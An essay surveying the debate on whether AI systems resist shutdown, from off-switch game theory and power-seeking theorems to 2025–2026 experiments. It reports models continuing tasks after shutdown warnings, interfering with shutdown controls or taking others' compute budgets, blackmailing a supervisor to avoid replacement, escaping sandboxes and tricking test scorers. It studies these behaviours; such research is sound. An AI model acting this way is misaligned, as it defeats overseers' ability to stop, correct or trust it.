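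Their remedy was to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate how much reward each action leads to in each situation and update the estimates after every step. Q-learning updates them as if the robot's next action will be the best one available, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Sarsa therefore gives a lower estimated value to places where people tend to interrupt the robot.

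For example, a robot can earn 1 point per step by moving between two places, or 0.9 by staying in the first. Points lose half their value with each step of delay, so the two choices are worth 2 and 1.8. If people interrupt the robot at least half the time in the second place, and it loses a point each time, going there is worth at most 1.75. A robot that takes interruptions into account will therefore stay where it is. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this problem in the long run, and that Sarsa does too if it updates its estimates from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

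This supports LeCun's case for engineering more than his case about evolution, because only one of the two methods learns to avoid interruptions, though neither is a product of evolution.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that designers could make a far more capable agent safely interruptible. This idealised agent, which no real computer could run, learns to act optimally in any world with computable, deterministic rules. They called it a "counter-example" to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would lower its expected reward. It refutes the claim that every such agent will resist, which Russell's wording sometimes implied. But Omohundro had said only that the drives would appear unless somebody counteracted them, and this agent's designers do counteract them.

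The agent leaves the button alone because it plans as though no interruption will come. This means it can't prepare for predictable interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. They also didn't know whether their approach would work for policy search, in which training adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Developers now commonly use policy search methods to train language models by reward.

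### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, all at Berkeley, took up the public dispute in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They cited LeCun's Business Insider interview for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to, and Omohundro for the opposite view. They noted that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments, and offered a simple model of the question, a game between a human and a robot.

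The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's final goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure how good the action is for her.

Suppose a robot believes that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because her decision gives it information about its own goal.

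But if she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. When *e* exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The limit of 0.4 equals the chance that the action is bad because, with these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should wait whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The limit on human error therefore falls as the robot becomes more confident.

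| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Human error rate above which the robot disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

LeCun and Russell had been arguing about a machine like the one in the last row, which is certain of its goal. Waiting for a human's decision gains it nothing if the human is perfectly rational and leaves it worse off otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if a robot is sure what the human wants, waiting is its best choice only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot has no survival instinct, and it would switch itself off if it were certain that the action was bad.

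The constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes her mistakes less harmful and waiting more attractive. But her decision must still depend on how good the action is. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting, and the robot would have as much reason to guard against her as against lightning. People would sometimes even want a machine to ignore its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button.

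In this game, Omohundro and Russell are right that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun is also right that engineers can remove that reason, but they do so by building a machine that is unsure of its goal and treats people's decisions as evidence about it. Leaving out a survival instinct would not give a machine either of these properties.

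The remedy also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. Uncertainty about other things doesn't help. A trading program may be very unsure of tomorrow's prices, but it learns nothing about them from its programmer's wish to switch it off.

Even a well-designed robot has less reason to wait for human approval as it learns what people want. Once it is 99 per cent sure, it will defer to them only if they err no more than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might also disable the switch first, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. Designers could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then make worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. This safeguard can therefore make the robot worse at its job even when nothing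 has gone wrong, unlike the brakes in LeCun's comparison with cars.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled people with limited reasoning ability and again found that a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. This finding applies to systems that take the switch into account when they plan. Orseau and Armstrong's agents can be certain of their goal and still leave the button alone, because they ignore the button when they plan.

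### Counting the goals that favour survival

The robot in the off-switch game has one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a thesis about many goals. Alexander Turner of Oregon State University and his co-authors tried to prove a version of the wider claim and posted their first attempt in December 2019, soon after LeCun's Facebook thread with Russell. The finished version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the thread, LeCun and Zador's article, and Pinker's conversation with Russell as raising the possibility that the whole concern comes from treating machines like people.

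They use Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used to describe his coffee robot. Their models have a finite number of situations, or states. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave.

One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues kept the maze and the ghosts but dropped the usual scoring, and asked what the best player would do under other reward functions. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), simplifies the example to three final outcomes: the player dies at once, ends up with a cherry or ends up with an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets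 the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so staying alive is best for two-thirds of these goals, even though the calculation gives death no special penalty. With a hundred outcomes, immediate death would be best for one goal in a hundred.

The theorem generalises this count. It starts with any reward function and considers every version made by reassigning its rewards among the states. If the agent could settle in several other states by staying on, avoiding shutdown maximises long-run average reward under at least as many of these versions as accepting shutdown does. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

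"Power" also has a technical meaning, which is roughly how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and one with nine to choose from can expect 9/10. An agent can seek power in this sense just by avoiding a dead end. Doing so doesn't always benefit the agent. In one of the paper's examples, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals.

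The proof is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism because it involves only states and rewards, not instincts. It shows much less about machines that people have built. Trained programs rarely find the optimal policy for a complicated task, and in the real world they have information about only part of their situation. Engineers also don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results don't "*prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power, although they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely.

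Another gap between the theorem and a trained system is that the finished program may not pursue the reward function engineers used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli write in a footnote that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will aim for reward in new situations. LeCun had made a similar point in the 2019 thread, when he said that trained programs carry out their tasks without regard to the objective.

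Turner and Tadepalli tried to avoid assuming optimal policies. They proved that a decision-maker will show the same statistical tendency if it is retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever one setting makes it choose death, swapping some of the values in that setting makes it choose survival. They speculated that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since people can direct a useful method at many tasks.

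But the condition is so broad that it covers an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random. That agent survives two times in three, so it too "tends to seek power". The tendency therefore doesn't show that a machine is trying to survive. Their example of an agent that isn't retargetable, which always goes to the ghost whatever its settings, may be more useful to engineers. Engineers would achieve something similar if they could make a robot stop on command whatever its other goals.

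### Whether a program's goal extends beyond its task

Responsible Intelligent Systems objected in a 2018 blog post that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. One reply is that a program could have a wider search space, but the post calls this question-begging because such a program will of course find dangerous tactics if its designers include them. Anyone who teaches chess to a military drone, it says, shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

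This is close to Omohundro's own conclusion about his chess robot. The post's only remaining objection is that a general search space would be infinite in so many dimensions that it would probably be unmanageable, so it is doubtful that anybody could build one.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says a system that reasons about consequences will by default resist shutdown if it understands the world well enough to connect being off with its goals going unmet. Such a system doesn't need to search everything to find its off switch. Designers of today's AI agents also don't list every action in advance. An agent that can type commands into a computer can write and run new programs, and OpenAI's agents got out of sandboxes meant to limit where they could look for a solution.

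### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine would have desires and plan rationally to satisfy them. He then asked what such a machine, which he called Sia, would probably do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires.

Gallow began by separating two claims that Bostrom had treated as one. More resources might help Sia, but it doesn't follow that she will try to get them. Gallow thinks being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. This criticism is sound. In the calculation about Omohundro's chess robot, the same distinction is the difference between *w*, the games the robot would win by staying on, and *qw* − *c*, which allows for the chance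 that resistance fails and for what the robot would give up by resisting.

Gallow also objects to arguments that rely on a convenient definition of "power". If power means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is useful to everyone by definition, but so is anything else that might help and costs nothing. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he examines whether the existing philosophical accounts are adequate. The formal papers avoid some of this difficulty by stipulating a reward and calculating its average, but they then apply only to machines that such a calculation describes well.

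Gallow found that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or resources. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe.

Turner and colleagues seem to have proved the opposite about survival, but they and Gallow count different things. They represent shutdown as a single state, so few goals rank it first. In Gallow's model, Sia's desires are about whole worlds, and the world goes on after somebody switches her off, in ways that she may like or dislike. If she has to choose between one future that includes her and one that doesn't, random desires will favour each half the time. If staying on would instead let her choose later among three futures, while shutdown still leads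 to only one, her favourite of the four will require her to stay on three times out of four. So the bias towards later choices that Gallow finds will sometimes favour survival, although he rightly insists that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival.

The assumption of random desires is the weak point if the result is meant to reassure anyone about real machines. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. That would make survival more useful to the machine, because most tasks that people give a machine require it to be running. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. This machine has to stay switched on until it delivers the milk, though Gallow is right that it has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of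 resources, which would only delay the delivery.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject the part of Bostrom's thesis that Gallow confirmed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about an agent that loses interest in chess. But the chess robot that objected to becoming a draughts player still has its old goal when it decides whether to let the engineers change it. The argument also doesn't apply to staying on, because switching a robot off stops it from acting but doesn't change its goal.

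### How far the theorems reach

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more concerned with what people have inferred from the idea that machines have a reason to stay on than with whether they have one. He separates three claims: that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve their goals; that many agents will pursue those things; and that many agents will pursue them so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim.

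He illustrates the gap with the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without destroying all its competitors, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people abroad.

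Thorstad applies his criticism both to Turner's theorem and to the formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that Omohundro had praised in 2016. In that model, a superintelligent machine divides the universe into regions and moves resources to wherever they best serve its goals. Nothing in those goals keeps it from draining a region they don't cover, just as nothing in the irrigation system's goal kept it from draining the river. Thorstad complains that theorems like these mostly describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so people can't just assume that a superintelligent one wouldn't understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. Pinker had made a similar point about the flooded town, but Thorstad treats understanding and motivation as separate questions and asks those worried about AI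 to argue for their view of each.

His further complaint, which he calls designer neutrality, is that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about how engineers choose a reward function. Their theorem can therefore show at most that engineers need to use some judgment. They didn't show that using good judgment would be hard.

These are serious objections to citing the theorems as proof of a coming catastrophe. They do less to support LeCun's original claim that a machine won't protect itself unless somebody builds in the drive. Thorstad grants that some of the theorems, including Turner's, most directly support the idea that a machine would avoid shutdown and keep its options open. A robot that disables its off switch to finish one job has taken very little power, but the people around it can no longer stop it. Thorstad's demand for argument also applies to the reassuring claim that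 designers will choose well, which needs evidence too.

### Goals with conditions attached

A more recent version of the evolutionary argument takes instrumental convergence into account. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote a paper answering Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition between AI developers already exposes AI systems to natural selection and could make them selfish. They replied that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals, with people choosing the cooperative systems. The Human Progress essay on HAL 9000 summarises their paper and then discusses Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on natural selection.

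According to the essay, the argument that having a goal gives a machine a reason to survive relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next because evolution shaped them all to serve survival and reproduction. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. The essay says there is no reason to expect future AI systems to develop persistent goals unless people let them evolve without supervision.

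This improves on LeCun's version because it connects evolution to goals that extend into the future, which the instrumental argument does assume. But natural selection isn't the only source of such goals. Companies train their systems to keep working on long jobs, resume them after interruptions and find ways around obstacles, because customers want assistants that can do this. A system with such a goal has a reason to keep running until the job is finished, even if the goal lasts no longer than that.

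The essay proposes that designers attach two conditions to every goal. The machine should pursue the goal only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. The first condition can give the machine a reason to delay being switched off. Suppose a robot earns a point for each cup of coffee it delivers while it is running. It earns 10 points if its owner switches it off after 10 cups, and 100 if she waits until it has delivered 100. The second condition is much better, provided the machine treats an instruction as part of its goal and not as an obstacle to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were trying to work out how to build such a machine.

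The essay also suggests setting the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This will often work, but it fails when the machine expects to get nothing anyway. Suppose a robot knows that its owner is about to switch it off before it has earned anything. It gets 0 if it complies. If it resists, it gets 0 if the designers' monitoring program detects the resistance and 1 otherwise, so even a 10 per cent chance of going undetected gives resistance an expected reward of 0.1. If detected resistance earned −1 instead, the expected reward would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the robot would comply. The designers would still have to define resistance, the same difficulty they faced with the coffee robot and the kitchen door.

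According to a footnote in the essay, an AI should always be indifferent to whether authorised people shut it down. Researchers had tried to design such a machine in 2015. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this approach makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. That would be an improvement on a robot that guards against its owner, but the robot would have no reason to protect the switch either. It might cut the switch's cable if the cable ran across its shortest route.

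## Shutdown experiments on language models

In 2016 nobody could test whether a machine would resist being switched off in order to finish a task, because no machine yet combined an open-ended task, some understanding of what being switched off means, and the tools to resist it. AI agents built on language models now have all three, at least in part. Their developers train them to follow instructions and finish tasks, not to survive. If they resist shutdown anyway, either LeCun was wrong that engineers would have to build in a motive to survive explicitly, or something other than a motive explains the behaviour.

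The first evidence came from questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human ratings chose more answers that avoided shutdown. But a model may not act the way it answers a questionnaire. Since 2025 researchers have mostly given models tools and a simulated job, and recorded what they do when someone announces a shutdown.

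### Three explanations and what they predict

A model might resist shutdown because it would then be unable to finish its task, which is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. It might also be imitating the human text it learned from, which includes many stories about machines that want to live, and continuing a similar scene in the usual way. Or it may have misread its instructions. If it gets one instruction to solve every problem and another to allow a shutdown, it has to guess which matters more.

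The debate of 2014–2017 rarely kept these apart, partly because no system existed on which they would have made different predictions. They do now.

| Change to the test | Survival as a means to the task | Imitation of human text | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
| The instructions clearly rank shutdown above the task | Resistance falls if the model gives the instruction more weight than the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
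| The model learns that a newer model will replace it | No change, if the task is lost either way | Resistance grows | No change |
| A clear rule forbids the only way to finish the task | More rule-breaking | No change | No change |
| Developers remove text about AI from the training data | No change | Resistance falls | No change |

A clear instruction does not distinguish very well between the task explanation and the misreading explanation, because it both tells the model how to rank its orders and gives it a new goal that may outweigh finishing the task.

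### The maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

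Palisade then told the models, in the user's message, to comply with shutdown. The rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent when the message said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent with a similar prompt. Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, so the two accounts may describe different conditions.

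Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, built its own version of the test and ran it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, the team argued that the models were confused about their instructions. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any response other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work.

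With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the user's message warned Gemini that it might be shut down and must comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, Gemini always mentioned the need to finish the task or avoid losing its progress in its written reasoning. When the researchers then specified that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. This result means that the true failure rate for that prompt is very probably below 0.3 per cent.

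The researchers also tried to provoke a wish to survive by telling Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. Gemini still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. When the order to shut down came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied in every run, even with the original wording. Neither result is what the imitation explanation predicts, although Gemini often suggested in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, so it may not have treated the threat as real.

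Google DeepMind's team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. It took the difference as further evidence that small changes of wording drive the behaviour. Palisade's researchers told the press that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". A member of Palisade's team later wrote that it had never claimed to have found a general wish to survive, and that both teams attributed much of the resistance to a push to complete the task. But he doubted that finding one prompt that removes a behaviour settles much, since with enough searching somebody can find such a prompt for almost any behaviour.

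Google DeepMind's team argued against an innate "survival drive", which Omohundro and Bostrom had not proposed. A model that fails to comply and whose reasoning keeps returning to the unfinished problems looks much like the chess robot. A commenter under the DeepMind post made this objection, adding that the models had probably recognised that staying on was useful but gave more weight to an explicit order. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the current task. In the general form, training leaves the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow form, together with ordinary obedience, explained everything they had seen.

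Omohundro's argument about the chess robot requires only that a machine's task give it a reason to stay on. If people give machines many different tasks and each task supplies such a reason, the machines will all tend to resist shutdown, even though none has a standing wish to survive. More encouragingly, the experiments suggest that an order can easily outweigh that reason. One clear paragraph of instructions was enough for the three models that Google DeepMind tested, and Thorstad thinks Palisade's results for every model except Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

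### Clear rules and blocked paths

To tell whether a model broke a rule because it misunderstood it or as a means to an end, researchers need a test in which the rule is clear and breaking it is only sometimes useful. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built such a test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-like computing jobs, such as preserving a training run before a cost-control system ended it, or submitting analyses before administrators retired the model's machine. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which might mean interfering with shutdown controls or taking another team's computing budget. The instructions never pointed out the shortcut. Every model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

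The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report differences between conditions from which the distribution of those runs can be calculated.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
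| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Two of these comparisons support the task explanation. When the official procedure stopped working and only the forbidden shortcut would finish the job, the models used the shortcut in 37 runs, up from 4. When the shortcut was permitted, they used it in 17 runs if it was useful and in 1 if it was not. The vague policy also had an effect, as the misreading explanation predicts, but a smaller one than the blocked procedure. Dramatic language about the stakes made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models were acting out a story.

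Misunderstanding is also a less likely explanation here than it was for the maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts towards completing the task. Before acting, the model had tried the official procedure in 74 of those cases and had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits in 69. It may not have understood what it opened, but a model that had simply missed the rule would not be expected to break it mainly when the official procedure failed.

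Even when the procedure was blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and usually left the job unfinished. For these models at least, this fits LeCun's remark that instrumental goals drive behaviour weakly. The behaviour varied widely between developers. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4. So did giving the model an approved way to report that it was stuck, which gives it less to gain from breaking a rule.

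Only some of the seven jobs involve shutdown. One of these, about submitting analyses, was among the three jobs where models took the shortcut most often. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed instrumental convergence, because a behavior that is useful for one job may not be useful for almost any goal. They also found no sign that the models were planning systematically against their users. Their results show that models sometimes break a rule because it helps them finish a job, and that they sometimes protect their own operation in this way.

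An incident outside the laboratory suggests the same thing. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored their tests, so that they could trick it into passing them. Some agents risked or ended their own runs in experiments that helped the others. An agent with a strong wish to survive would be unlikely to do that, but it makes sense if continuing to run matters only as a means to something else, as survival does for Pinker's honeybee. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warned that these agents made mistakes.

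### Blackmail and stories about machines

In the experiment that attracted the most public attention, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tried similar scenarios on sixteen models from different companies, and many of them also used blackmail or leaked confidential information.

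The threat of replacement was sometimes enough, even when the company's plans didn't conflict with the model's assigned goal. This is hard to explain by the task alone, because a better model could take over and still complete it. But the prompt's wording may have supplied the motive. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi relayed an informal test by Wyatt Walls that suggested the self-preservation depended on a single line of the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. One person replied that the line made the purpose of the test fairly obvious.

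In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how far such experiments can be trusted. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered enough of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last question. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation.

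Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisited the blackmail results in *Teaching Claude Why*. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". It said that the later stages of training, which shape a model into an assistant, had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Examples of good conduct did not fix it, and the best remedy was to teach the model why the behaviour is wrong. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests. This is a developer's account of its own product, and removing a behaviour through training doesn't show what caused it.

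Better evidence about imitation comes from experiments that vary a model's training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, was always one that would serve many different goals.

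A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the figure fell to 31 per cent. When they kept the ordinary text and added made-up documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1 per cent of the training data, it fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly instead raised it to 51 per cent. On a separate set of questions, for which they had written no documents, the documents about good behaviour reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, but those about bad behaviour had no effect.

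A model guessing between two options would choose the bad one half the time, so 45 per cent is not evidence of a strong urge to survive. The scenarios also cover deception and other misconduct, and choosing an option is not the same as acting on it. But the differences between the models can only come from what they read, and the effect of that reading lasted through later training as an assistant. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had read the good examples.

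More personal text can have a similar effect. For *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained one model on answers in which it argued for its continued operation as something that mattered to it, and another on answers that recommended the same thing only for practical reasons. The first kind of answer produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour in new situations. In one, a user repeatedly asked the model, which was working as a university help-desk assistant, for a short note about an incident, and it kept recommending that the university leave it running. LeCun could fairly call this explicit design, since the researchers trained the attitude in deliberately, but a model might learn to talk the same way from text that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

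### Arguing for whichever role it has

In another 2026 experiment, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tested whether models favour themselves, without asking them if they want to survive (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*). They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its current AI system with one that scores slightly better. They gave each scenario to a model twice, casting it once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. An impartial model would give the same advice both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when cast as that system, but replacing it when cast as the replacement.

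Of 23 models, 13 favoured themselves both as the current system and as the replacement in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would argue against itself in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this almost never happened. Biased models cited the cost and risk of switching when they were the current system and dismissed them when they were the replacement.

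They describe this as self-preservation, but it looks at least as much like salesmanship. The proposed replacement also argues for itself, even though it isn't yet in use and has nothing to preserve. A person asked to play either part would probably do the same.

Reasoning weakened the bias, which also fits the task explanation poorly. If models favoured themselves because they had worked out that staying in use serves their goals, more time to reason should strengthen the bias. One model, Qwen3-8B, favoured itself in 85.6 per cent of scenarios without a reasoning step and in 41.6 per cent with one. The bias was also strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, where either choice is easy to defend, and it shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model. That last result is compatible with Bostrom's view that a software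 agent may value the survival of its goals more than the survival of any one copy, but people also tend to feel this way about their children and their life's work.

LeCun's argument did not account for motives acquired through imitation. By imitating people, a model can pick up traces of human fear and ambition that it did not evolve and no engineer chose to include. The model may learn only a way of talking, but an agent with access to email can still do harm by acting it out.

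Pinker complained that people who feared AI were projecting human psychology onto machines. Many stories in the training data do this by giving computers a human fear of death. A model that learns from those stories may come to behave a little like the computers in them. Pinker was right to criticise the projection as an argument, but it can become one of the causes of the behaviour. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that developers can weaken this cause by changing the training data. That change would not help with an agent that breaks a rule because its official procedure has stopped working.
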